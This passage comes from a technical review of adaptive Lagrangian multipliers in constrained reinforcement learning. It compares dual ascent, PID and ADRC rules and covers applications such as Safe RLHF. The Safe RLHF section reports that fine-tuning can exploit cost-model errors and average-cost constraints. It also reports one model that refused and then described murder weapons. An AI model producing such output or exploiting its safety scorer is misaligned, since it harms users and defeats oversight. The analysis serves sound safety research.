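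Kwon and colleagues then let λ adapt while the agent was working, starting from 0 and taking one step of dual ascent after each episode. For comparison, they used the training tasks to choose a constant λ for each environment. They picked the value with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. No tested value qualified in CarGoal, so they used the one that came closest. The table shows results on new tasks, averaged over three training seeds.

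| Environment | Largest usable λ | Constant chosen | Episodes over budget: constant | Episodes over budget: adaptive | Return: constant | Return: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 | 19.0% | 18.0% | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0.150 | 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 | 18.7% | 16.4% | 0.484 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 | 18.0% | 15.8% | 220.8 | 218.5 |
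| Ant | 30 | 10 | 17.4% | 18.4% | 274.4 | 286.4 |

The differences are small and do not consistently favour either method. Adaptation reduced both violations and return in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and raised both in Ant. In DarkRoom, it did very slightly better on both measures. In PointGoal, it raised return and left the share of violations unchanged, but even the better agent reached the goal in only 16% of its last few episodes. The two methods also differ in how strongly they penalise cost. In three environments the adaptive multiplier rose above the chosen constant, so a larger constant might have produced the same shift in results. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a constant equal to the average adaptive value.

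This setting should favour adaptation, because the budget changes from one deployment to the next. In DarkRoom the budget ranges from 1 to 15, and a fixed weight must be the same for all of these values. Adaptation may have gained so little because the weight had little time to adjust. A deployment in HalfCheetah or Ant lasts only ten episodes and begins with no penalty.

An average cost can also hide how violations are distributed. In Ant, switching on the multiplier lowered the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% (the same agent at λ = 0) to 18.4%. But the average excess over the budget, counting episodes within budget as zero, rose from 1.56 to 2.23, so the episodes that broke the budget exceeded it by more on average.

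### The dispute over penalties and constraints

The case for a fixed penalty is mostly practical. The designer defines one objective, which stays the same throughout training, and uses familiar tools. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, concede that moderate tuning of a penalty often gives an acceptable result. They also recommend penalties for soft preferences, where any threshold between acceptable and unacceptable would be artificial.

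An adapted weight adds a second learning process, which can fail in its own ways. Roy and colleagues showed this by training an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, that it never touch the ground. The multiplier and the policy updates kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed, and it did not recover when they replaced the constraint with a feasible one. Scaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on reward always add up to 1 prevented the collapse. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful warning that a constraint may be impossible to satisfy, but someone has to notice it before the network breaks down.

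Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that the simplest Lagrangian updates do not converge on their example with cos x and sin x, which no fixed coefficient can solve. The method finds the solution once they damp the changes in the multiplier, but damping adds another setting to tune.

Their main argument for constraints is that a bad step size for the multiplier does less harm than a bad penalty coefficient. The coefficient determines the target trade-off, while the step size affects only how well and how quickly training reaches it. They tested this on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes.

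None of the 20 coefficients brought the average within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it near 50% and never above 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Of the 20 step sizes, 15 reached the target, and the five smallest were too slow to reach it in the available training time. The constrained model classified 84% of examples correctly, compared with 74% for the penalised model closest to the target.

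Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good coefficient between 1 and 2.15. At least on this task, the range of good step sizes is much wider than the range of good coefficients. Classification is also easier than reinforcement learning in one important way, because the data do not change when the model does, whereas a robot that changes its policy also changes which hazards it meets.

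### What tuning costs

An adaptive run takes little more time than a run with a fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues measured an overhead of 5.2% in the classification task and 1.6% in sparse network training, where each run took about eight minutes. At that rate, a search that needs seven fixed-penalty runs would take 57 minutes, and one adaptive run would take 8.3 minutes. The time saving disappears if the designer also has to try seven step sizes for the adaptive method.

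In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the λ-profiles took 1000 training runs, or about 10 billion steps. A designer who wanted only a usable constant could use fewer runs. Five rounds of bisection narrow a range from 0 to 8 to a width of 0.25, but results vary between seeds, so each round may need several runs to show whether a constant keeps the cost within the limit. Dual ascent used the same step size in all four tasks, whereas the best constant differed in each. This suggests that a step size carries over to new tasks better than a weight does, although Spoor and colleagues left a systematic study of such settings to future work.

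Adapting the weight also takes preparation. The designer has to choose the threshold, and Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study in which an unconstrained agent was first trained to find typical costs. They avoid this step by counting how often a behaviour occurs, so the designer can state the threshold directly as a percentage of time. Kwon and colleagues needed their sweep of eight constants to set an upper bound for the adaptive multiplier in each environment. The sweep took little compute because it required no retraining.

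A constant weight close to λ\* gives a steadier training run than dual ascent, but to find that constant, the designer has to train agents with weights on both sides of λ\*, and those with weights below it finish training above the limit. On a physical robot, a fair comparison would set the violations of a single adaptive run against those of the whole search, but none of these studies reports the total for the search.

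## Benchmark experiments: rules for updating the weight

Spoor and colleagues found that agents trained with dual ascent can spend much of their training above the cost limit. Several newer methods try to shorten these violations. Some change how λ responds to cost, while others change the learning signal or the policy update. Many combine several changes, so a lower violation rate does not always mean the rule for λ is better.

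### Why dual ascent overshoots

Dual ascent adds every violation to λ, so λ reflects the whole history of violations. In theory, the agent learns the best policy for each λ before the next update, but a neural network takes only a few small steps between updates, so its cost falls slowly after λ rises. Measuring the cost adds another delay, because one batch of episodes gives a noisy estimate, and averaging over recent batches to reduce the noise mixes in the costs of older policies.

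This example uses invented numbers. The cost limit is 25. An agent fully trained at a given λ would have a cost of 100 − 50λ, or 0 if this is negative, so λ = 1.5 meets the limit exactly. Training starts at λ = 0 with a cost of 100. In each round, λ rises by 0.01 times the violation, and the policy's cost then moves a fifth of the way towards its fully trained value.

| Round | Measured cost | λ after the update | Cost if fully trained at this λ |
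|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.75 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 64.1 | 2.36 | 0 |
| 8 | 26.2 | 2.88 | 0 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 1.75 | 12.3 |
| 21 | 22.0 | 1.19 | 40.4 |
| 26 | 31.6 | 1.42 | 29.0 |

λ passes 1.5 in round 3, but the cost is still about 80, so λ keeps rising until round 8. The agent then becomes far more cautious than the limit requires and gives up reward. By the time the cost has recovered, λ has dropped to 1.19, which is too low, and from round 22 the cost exceeds the limit again.

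A smaller step size would not solve the problem. At 0.001 the cost no longer swings below the limit, but it is still about 28 after 50 rounds. The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods require λ to change slowly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

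### The PID rule

Stooke and colleagues treat λ as the output of a controller meant to hold the cost at its limit, much as a thermostat holds a temperature. Dual ascent corresponds to integral control, which responds to the accumulated difference between the cost and its limit. In one of their Safety Gym runs, λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the illustration, where λ peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. This lag is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

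Their alternative is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative, which is among the most widely used techniques in engineering. With a measured cost J and a limit d, each update computes

- the current violation, Δ = J − d
- the accumulated violation, new I = the larger of 0 and I + Δ
- the latest increase in cost, D = the larger of 0 and J − previous J

and then sets

λ = the larger of 0 and K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · D.

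The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each response. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is dual ascent with step size K_I, because λ equals K_I · I and each update adds K_I · Δ to λ, with a floor at zero.

The proportional term K_P · Δ responds to the present violation, so it raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers λ as soon as the cost drops below it, before the accumulated total shrinks. With K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.05 in the illustration, λ jumps to 4.5 in the first round. The cost drops below the limit in round 8, reaches a minimum of 16.8 instead of 4.8, and then approaches 25 without exceeding it again.

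The derivative term responds to rising costs even while the policy is within the limit. If the cost rises from 15 to 20, dual ascent still lowers λ because the cost is 5 below the limit, whereas the derivative term adds 5K_D to λ. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it does not slow down an improvement.

The integral term is still necessary because, once the cost has settled at the limit, the other two terms are zero and only the integral term can keep λ positive. With the proportional term alone, the cost in the illustration would settle at about 46.

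Stooke and colleagues support the rule by analyzing a simplified problem with an equality constraint, in which the proportional term adds damping to the joint motion of the policy and λ. They leave a more rigorous analysis of the combined rule to future work.

### Safety Gym results from 2020

The experiments covered robots ranging from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Dual ascent overshot or oscillated in most environments. In a button-pressing task with Doggo, adding a proportional term removed the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while the return stayed high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot at the limit of 200.

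Raising the step size of dual ascent also reduced the oscillations. With K_I = 0.1, the cost stayed under control, but λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the final return was lower. At K_I = 0.001, a proportional term kept λ fairly steady, so the agent could keep learning the task in every update. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced total violation during training at almost every K_I below 0.1.

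These gains come from the update rule, because the dual ascent baseline shared the algorithm's other changes. One of those changes divides the combined signal by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not cause huge policy updates. Another keeps separate value estimates for reward and cost, like Geibel and Wysotzki's two tables, because λ can change quickly.

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues called their results with a PID rule a new state of the art for Safety Gym, but they had tuned the rule's gains by hand. Spoor and colleagues later tested one setting of the rule and found that it did not help on every task.

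### Estimating disturbances

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID control is too sensitive to its gains. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything other than λ that changes the cost as one disturbance. This includes noise and the pressure towards riskier behaviour as the agent learns to earn more reward. The controller estimates the disturbance from recent changes in cost and sets λ to cancel it.

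ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the cost is initially steady at 100, the limit is 25, and the speed setting is 0.1 per update, the target is about 80 after 10 updates, 55 after 20 and 32 after 40. A cost of 70 at update 10 therefore counts as better than required, although it is far above the limit.

Substituting the disturbance estimate into the rule gives

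λ = K_P · (J − r) + K_I · (sum of past gaps) + K_D · (change in the gap) − (acceleration of r),

where the gap is J − r. This is a PID rule with a moving target, one correction term, and gains that depend on a number ω, the speed of the disturbance estimate:

K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁, K_D = ω + k₂.

The user chooses k₁ and k₂, and the algorithm calculates a lower bound for ω from observed changes in cost. Mingxu Zhang and colleagues describe dual ascent and PID control as special cases of this rule, but that is true only if k₁ and k₂ can take any value. Their method requires both to be positive, and under that restriction ADRC cannot reproduce the gains of their PID baseline, K_P = 0.1 and K_I = K_D = 0.01. Matching K_D requires ω below 0.01. Matching K_I then requires k₁ above 1, which makes K_P more than ten times the baseline value.

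The experiments tested three robots (Car, Racecar and Ant) on the Goal, Button, Push and Circle tasks with four learning algorithms, five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows results for PPO. The violation rate is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit.

| Task | Violation rate: dual ascent | Violation rate: PID | Violation rate: ADRC | Average cost: dual ascent | Average cost: PID | Average cost: ADRC |
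|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 84.1 | 69.0 | 34.2 |
| Car, Circle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 33.5 | 31.2 | 18.9 |
| Racecar, Goal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 54.2 | 49.0 | 30.1 |
| Racecar, Push | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 35.5 | 49.7 | 29.4 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in all four tasks, although results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points. PID control had more violations than dual ascent in two of the tasks, which may be because it used the same gains in every task.

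The advantage did not hold for every learning algorithm. With DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored experience, about 99% of episodes in the Car Button task exceeded the limit under all three rules. In the Racecar Button task, ADRC had more violations than dual ascent with both algorithms (85% against 76% with DDPG, and 84% against 72% with TD3).

An ablation with PPO on Racecar Goal separates the moving target from the adaptive gains.

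| Target | Gains | Violation rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the limit | Same as PID | 79.3% | 46.4 |
| Moving | Same as PID | 54.1% | 34.7 |
| Fixed at the limit | Adaptive | 65.4% | 36.4 |
| Moving | Adaptive | 33.1% | 21.2 |

The moving target alone reduced violations by 25 percentage points and the adaptive gains alone by 14. However, the full method's violation rate on the same task was 47.1% in the main comparison, 14 points higher than in the ablation, so some of the differences in the ablation could be due to chance. Five settings for the speed of the moving target gave violation rates between 33% and 63%, all lower than PID's, but this is a wide range for a method meant to need little tuning.

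Fewer violations sometimes came with lower returns. In a task where a simulated hopper must limit its speed, ADRC with the TRPO algorithm reduced the violation rate from 39.3% under PID to 0.9%. The average return during training also fell by 25%, from 1448 to 1081, and the average cost fell from 24.4 to 12.0, less than half the limit. Some of the safety improvement therefore came from a more cautious policy, which a user might also have obtained by running PID with a lower limit. In a swimming task, ADRC raised the return from 27.7 to 35.7 with TRPO but lowered it from 32.5 to 29.1 with PPO.

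ADRC's inventors chose the tasks and the settings for both their rule and its competitors, as is usual in this literature. PID control did better in its inventors' experiments than in later ones, so the size of ADRC's advantage will remain uncertain until other groups test it against carefully tuned baselines.

### A different multiplier for each state

All the rules so far adjust a single λ, as Geibel and Wysotzki use one ξ in every state. In the earlier example with warm and cold starts, using one weight for both lost 10 tonnes on the cold batches. A weight that varies by state could avoid this loss.

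In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. They require that the agent never violates the safety condition from any starting state, which corresponds to ω = 0. They argue that a single multiplier for all states would make the agent too cautious in safe regions and not cautious enough in dangerous ones.

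Such networks make training less stable. Each state's multiplier can overshoot, as a single λ does. The network also spreads this error, because raising its output in one state usually raises it in similar states. A penalty meant for a dangerous state can therefore affect safe states nearby. As the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the network may lose the penalties it learned for dangerous states that no longer appear in its training data.

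Gradient ascent on the network's parameters also changes the multipliers by the wrong amounts. For example, a network with one parameter w might output a multiplier of 2w in a dangerous state and w in a safe neighbouring state. At w = 1 the multipliers are 2 and 1. The cost is 0.1 above its limit in the dangerous state and 0.02 below its limit in the safe one. With a step size of 1, dual ascent on two separate multipliers would change them to 2.10 and 0.98. Gradient ascent on w adds 0.09 to w, the average of 0.1 × 2 and −0.02 × 1, so the multipliers become 2.18 and 1.09. The dangerous state's multiplier rises almost twice as much as intended, and the safe state's multiplier rises when it should fall.

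Jiaming Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a target multiplier for each state and train the network to match these targets. In the example, the best fit is w = 1.036, which gives multipliers of about 2.07 and 1.04. The dangerous state's multiplier is now much closer to its target. The safe state's multiplier is still too high because one parameter cannot fit both targets, but a larger network could fit both.

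Their other change is a quadratic penalty on violations, with strength κ. If a state has a multiplier of 2 and a violation of 0.1, and κ is 10, the next policy update uses a multiplier of 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3. The network is then trained to output 3 for that state. The penalty acts much like the proportional term in PID control, because the policy responds to a violation before the network's output has changed. If the total violation stays above 1/κ, the algorithm increases κ up to a cap.

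This method can make the agent too cautious in some states. It measures violation by the expected discounted number of unsafe steps, which is never negative, so with exact estimates the target for a multiplier never falls. If the agent temporarily overestimates the danger of a safe state, the extra penalty may remain. The method also uses the higher of two cost estimates to avoid underestimating risk, which makes overestimates more likely.

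The convergence proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly and that the policy's value and costs have a convex structure, which neural network policies generally lack. It also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists. One may not exist when no risk is permitted, as in the earlier example with value √a and risk a, where no finite λ is large enough.

In some states, a violation is already unavoidable, for example when a car is too close to a wall to stop. The multiplier can then grow without limit and still not prevent the violation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis can identify such states if the dynamics are known, but Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the traditional grid-based method has in practice been limited to about six state variables. Newer methods learn an approximation together with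 the policy.

Jiaming Zhang and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones in safety and return. They also found that an earlier quadratic-penalty method, designed for a single multiplier, did little to stabilize multiplier networks and often reduced task performance. This suggests that the penalty alone is not enough and that fitting the network to targets also matters.

### How the scale of the signals changes the weight

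Like λ and the step size of dual ascent, the gains in the PID rule depend on the units of reward and cost. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the training run unless every gain is also multiplied by ten. The relative size of reward and cost can also change as the agent improves.

Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. (A gradient points in the direction in which a small policy change increases a quantity fastest, and its length is the rate of increase.) Reward and cost then influence the policy equally at λ = 1. If the reward gradient has length 6 and the cost gradient has length 2, the ratio is 3, so a scaled λ of 1 has the same effect as an unscaled λ of 3. At a solution where the constraint limits the reward, the weighted gradients cancel, so the scaled λ should be close to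 1 whatever the units of reward and cost.

They tested the correction in a simple navigation task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three training runs differed greatly without the correction but were almost identical with it. The rule for λ was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the correction.

### Normalising before or after adding

Scaling causes a different problem in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for fine-tuning language models. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The advantage of an attempt is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

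The obvious way to add a constraint is to calculate reward minus λ times cost for every attempt and then normalise the result. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this distorts the weights. Let σ_R, σ_C and σ_S be the standard deviations of reward, cost and their weighted sum within a group. If Z_R and Z_C are the separately normalised reward and cost, the advantage is

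(σ_R/σ_S) · Z_R − λ(σ_C/σ_S) · Z_C.

The divisor σ_S depends on λ. This does not change the balance between reward and cost within a group, because both terms have the same divisor, but it does change the balance between groups.

Suppose half the attempts in one group reach a goal for a reward of 1, and none touch lava. In a second group, all attempts reach the goal, but half touch lava at a cost of 1. In the first group, σ_S is 0.5 and every advantage is +1 or −1. In the second, σ_S is 0.5λ, so λ cancels and every advantage is again +1 or −1. The table compares these advantages with those obtained by normalising reward and cost separately and then applying λ.

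| λ | Size of advantages, added first: goal group | Added first: lava group | Normalised first: goal group | Normalised first: lava group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If the algorithm adds before normalising, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 has no effect on either group. Dual ascent could then keep raising λ without making the agent avoid lava more strongly. If the algorithm normalises before adding, the influence of the lava group grows in proportion to λ.

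Constrained GRPO therefore normalises each signal separately and then adds the weighted advantages. This preserves the intended weights on the normalised signals but not the original exchange rate between reward and cost. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a violation count about twice as much when it occurs in 1 of 16 attempts as in 8 of 16. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not exactly preserve the original objective. An adaptive λ can compensate for this change because it keeps adjusting until the agent meets the threshold, whereas a designer using fixed weights would have to account for it.

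Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders in a 10 by 10 grid where lava covers 20% of the cells. The agent must reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery above 10%, with a threshold of 1% for each type of violation. Over 512,000 training episodes, learning was more stable when the algorithm normalised first. They also report better adherence to constraints and equal or better task performance in a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

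### Guiding the policy back to safety

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses oscillation in off-policy learning, where the agent reuses stored experience from earlier policies. When a policy meets the cost limit, λ starts to fall, and the pursuit of reward can push the policy back over the limit. The agent then spends little time learning how to earn more reward within the limit, and its value estimates for safe behaviour may be unreliable.

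The method keeps the usual Lagrangian framework and adds a safety-guiding constraint to the policy update. When the agent's action in a stored state has a predicted cost above the limit, the algorithm samples random actions nearby. It scores each action by its predicted excess cost plus a penalty for its distance from the original action, and selects the one with the lowest score. Suppose the limit is 25, the original action has a predicted cost of 31, and the distance penalty is 10 per unit. The original action scores 6. An action 0.2 away with a predicted cost of 27 scores 2 + 2 = 4, and one 0.5 away with a predicted cost of 25 scores 0 + 5 = 5. The algorithm selects the closer action, even though its predicted cost is still above the limit, and trains the policy to move towards it.

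The guidance has no effect if the original action is within the limit. It has its own multiplier, which the algorithm retains after the policy becomes feasible so that the guidance can resume as soon as the policy becomes infeasible again. The guidance applies only during training and does not replace unsafe actions while the agent is running.

The guidance depends on accurate cost predictions. To correct a general bias, the algorithm subtracts from each prediction the difference between the average predicted cost and the average cost observed in recent episodes. If predictions average 30 and observed costs average 26, it lowers every prediction by 4. This correction can't fix errors that affect only some states, and Yifan Liu and colleagues describe it as a heuristic.

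In Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they report that adding the guidance to Lagrangian versions of two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3, led to substantially fewer violations and smaller swings in cost, with similar or better returns. They attribute the improvement to the guided policy update, not to a better rule for the main λ. The ADRC results for TD3 in the Car Button task also suggest that changing the rule for λ is sometimes not enough, since about 99% of episodes exceeded the limit whichever rule the agent used.

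## Reports from applications

Engineers who apply these algorithms have to find a reward, a cost and a threshold that fit an existing process, whereas benchmark tasks are designed to test algorithms. Their reports can show which thresholds are workable and which obstacles arise in practice. They are weak evidence about the weight rule, because an applied project usually changes the data, the network and the learning signal along with the weight. Published cases are also biased toward successes, since teams whose controllers failed have little reason to write about them.

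### A simulated nuclear plant

When a nuclear plant raises and lowers its output to follow electricity demand, the resulting temperature swings can damage components. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, trained an agent to set the output of a simulated 320-megawatt reactor. The reward at each step is minus the squared difference between demand and output. One cost is 1 whenever the temperature at the inlet of a heat exchanger is too low, and the other is 1 whenever the temperature at its outlet is too high.

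Sun and colleagues wanted to limit the probability that an episode of 2250 steps ever leaves the safe range. They replaced this probability with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least as large, and then replaced that number with a discounted one under a tighter limit. The limit for each temperature is δ(1 − γ), where δ is the permitted risk. This substitution is safe but very strict. They do not state the δ they used, but with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9975, for example, the limit is 0.000125. A policy that is unsafe for one step at the start of 1 episode in 1000 would exceed this limit, although its risk is only 0.001.

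Each multiplier starts at 0, rises while its constraint is violated, and never falls. This stops the agent from oscillating between feasible and infeasible policies, but any multiplier that rises too high will stay there. The comparison with fixed multipliers used 30 simulated test episodes. The score in the last column is the reward minus the number of violations.

| Multiplier | Share of time in violation | Score |
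|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.15% | −251.84 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 36.98% | −1600.28 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.23% | −746.00 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% | −261.85 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% | −258.42 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% | −273.03 |

The learned multipliers more than halved the violation rate of the best constant, and Sun and colleagues conclude that learning multipliers is better than fixing them. But the learned multipliers could differ between the two temperatures, while each baseline used a single constant, and the table gives one result per setting with no measure of variation. The choice of network affected the violation rate far more than learning the multipliers did. With a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, the violation rate under the same multiplier rule was 7.96%.

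A rate of 0.15% is an average of about 3.4 unsafe steps per episode. The strict limit allows fewer than one unsafe step per temperature, so the agent exceeded it. The agent may still have met the original limit on risk if most of the unsafe steps fell in a few episodes, but the share of time in violation does not show how many episodes contained an unsafe step.

These rates also come from a simplified model of the plant, because one run of the detailed simulator takes days. When the researchers moved an agent to the detailed simulator, they limited how fast it could change the output. The agent still began to oscillate as the inlet temperature approached its limit, and other parts of the plant became unstable. They suspect that the simplified model, which they fitted to smooth changes in demand, leaves out how strongly reactor power responds to abrupt changes.

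### A simulated wireless network

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for URLLC Traffic in Wireless Networks* (Ben-Khalifa, Assaad and Debbah, 2018) applies Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted value ξV − ρ directly. In the simulation, a base station divides five channels between two users. Each packet expires after one time slot, and sending it over several channels makes it more likely to arrive. The reward is the expected number of packets delivered. An episode fails and incurs a cost of 1 when either user's average loss rate exceeds 0.55. The probability of failure must stay below a threshold w, whose value the paper does not give.

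The weight ξ is 0.1 throughout, chosen without a search over other values, so a failure counts as much as losing ten packets. In one example, the risk over the remaining time slots was 0.42 if the base station always gave the users two and three channels, but 0.02 under the minimum-risk policy. The example shows the benefit of responding to losses, but it does not test the choice of ξ, because the minimum-risk policy has ξ = 0.

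The learning algorithm also differs from the 2005 algorithm. It keeps three tables, one each for the maximum-value policy, the minimum-risk policy and the weighted policy. The third table stores value and risk as one number, so no table holds the weighted policy's own risk, which the controller would need to compare with w.

The simulated requirement is far easier to meet than the real one. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues target services such as autonomous driving, which may lose at most one packet in 100,000. An agent that learns from observed failures would need a very large number of packets to estimate a risk that small.

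### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people prefer. If people give one overall preference, each must decide how much harm to accept from a helpful answer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated judgements of helpfulness and harm, and treated harm as a constraint. They describe this as the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

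Their annotators compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. The reward model learns a score R from the helpfulness comparisons. Its predicted probability that people find response A more helpful than response B is

1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)).

The cost model learns a harmfulness score C in the same way. Its training also pushes C above 0 for responses labeled unsafe and below 0 for the others.

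The constraint limits the average of C over prompts and responses. The threshold was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. Fine-tuning alternates between updates of the language model and updates of the multiplier:

new λ = λ · exp(α · λ · (average cost − threshold)).

With α = 0.04, an average cost of −1 and a threshold of −3, an update raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.083 but a multiplier of 0.1 only to 0.1008. This form of the update keeps λ positive, but a multiplier that has dropped during a safe phase rises slowly when harmful responses return.

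The results are now of historical interest, because the starting point was Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Annotators judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. The helpfulness rating from human comparisons rose by 364 Elo points, meaning people would prefer the new model's response about nine times out of ten. Each round also used new annotations, and rounds after the first added prompts on which the model had failed, so the improvement reflects better data as well as the adaptive weight.

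A separate experiment compared the adaptive multiplier with seven constants from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Training with 0.01 or 0.5 sacrificed harmlessness, and training with 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Constants of 1 and 2 improved the model, but less than the adaptive multiplier did. In theory, the right constant should do as well as the adaptive multiplier. Either the seven values did not include it or, as may have happened in the Button and Push tasks, the adaptive run benefited from a low penalty at some stage of training.

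### Safe on average, harmful on some prompts

Dai and colleagues first wrote a constraint under which no response to any prompt may have a cost above 0. They considered this difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

An average allows safe answers to compensate for harmful ones. Suppose 90 answers have a cost of −5 and 10 harmful answers have a cost of +10. The average is −3.5, which meets a threshold of −3 even though a tenth of the answers are harmful. If the model then lowers the cost of its safe answers to −8, the average falls to −6.2, and dual ascent would reduce the penalty while the ten harmful answers remain. Since costs can be negative, Markov's inequality does not apply, and a limit on the average does not limit the share of harmful answers.

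Assigning a cost of 1 to harmful answers and 0 to all others would make the average cost equal the probability of a harmful answer, as in the earlier fix for probability limits. The limit would still apply only to the average over prompts, so with a threshold of 0.05, a model could answer 95% of prompts safely and always give a harmful answer to the remaining 5%. Each prompt is in effect a starting state, and Geibel and Wysotzki required the limit to hold from every relevant starting state.

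Whether the model satisfies the safety constraint depends on the mix of prompts it receives. If the dangerous prompts made up 20% of requests instead of 5%, the same model would have a harmful rate of 0.20, and an attacker who sent only those prompts would get a harmful answer every time.

### Errors in the cost model

An explosion in the chemical plant is easy to recognise, but a language model's safety cost comes from another network, the cost model, which can be wrong. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test responses as safe or unsafe. In the second and third rounds, when the data included prompts from deliberate attacks, its accuracy was 84.54% and 85.88%.

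Suppose 100 of 1000 responses are harmful and a cost model misses 14 of them. If training replaces the 86 it detects with safe answers, the cost model finds no harm, but the true rate is 1.4%. Training can also raise the true rate above this, because harmful answers that the cost model misses carry no penalty, and some earn a higher reward for being helpful to the person who asked. The cost model's accuracy on responses from before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the responses that training produces.

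The multiplier λ cannot correct this error, because it depends only on the measured cost. If the cost model's estimates wrongly put the policy well within the limit, λ falls. A stricter threshold helps if all cost estimates are slightly too low, but not if the model assigns a cost of −8 to a whole category of harmful answers.

Some responses are hard to classify because they mix refusal with harm. When asked about murder weapons, the model from the first round declined to answer and then described suitable ones. The final figure of 2.45% does not depend on the cost model because people made the judgements, but their judgements were noisy too. In the comparisons used for training, the annotators' agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%.

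### Later methods for language models

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that process images as well as text. Constrained GRPO, like Safe RLHF, uses an adaptive multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead proposes a fixed penalty, the opposing position in the dispute described earlier.

Other methods replace the limit on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) uses a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs. A constraint on the distribution can prevent very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. A high-confidence guarantee reduces the risk of relying on too few samples. Neither helps if the cost model systematically scores a harmful answer as safe, because more samples would repeat the same error.

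The 2026 paper also mentions SafeDPO (2025), which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. An operator could then change the trade-off without fine-tuning the model again, but would still need a cost signal that detects harm.

### Short-video recommendation at Kuaishou

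*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) treats each visit to the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou as an episode and each recommended video as an action. The reward is the time the user spends watching, and the constraints require minimum totals of other responses, such as likes, shares and comments. These constraints protect user satisfaction rather than safety, but they have the same mathematical form as limits on cost. The paper does not give numerical values for the minimums.

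Cai and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning a weighted sum. First, adding all responses together forces them to share a discount factor and lets frequent signals outweigh rare ones. Every view produces a watch time, but users in their public dataset liked only 1.61% of the videos and commented on 0.24%. Second, several constraints need several multipliers, and a grid search over them would take too many training runs. Dual ascent is meant to avoid such a search, but Roy and colleagues also had trouble with it when they imposed five requirements together.

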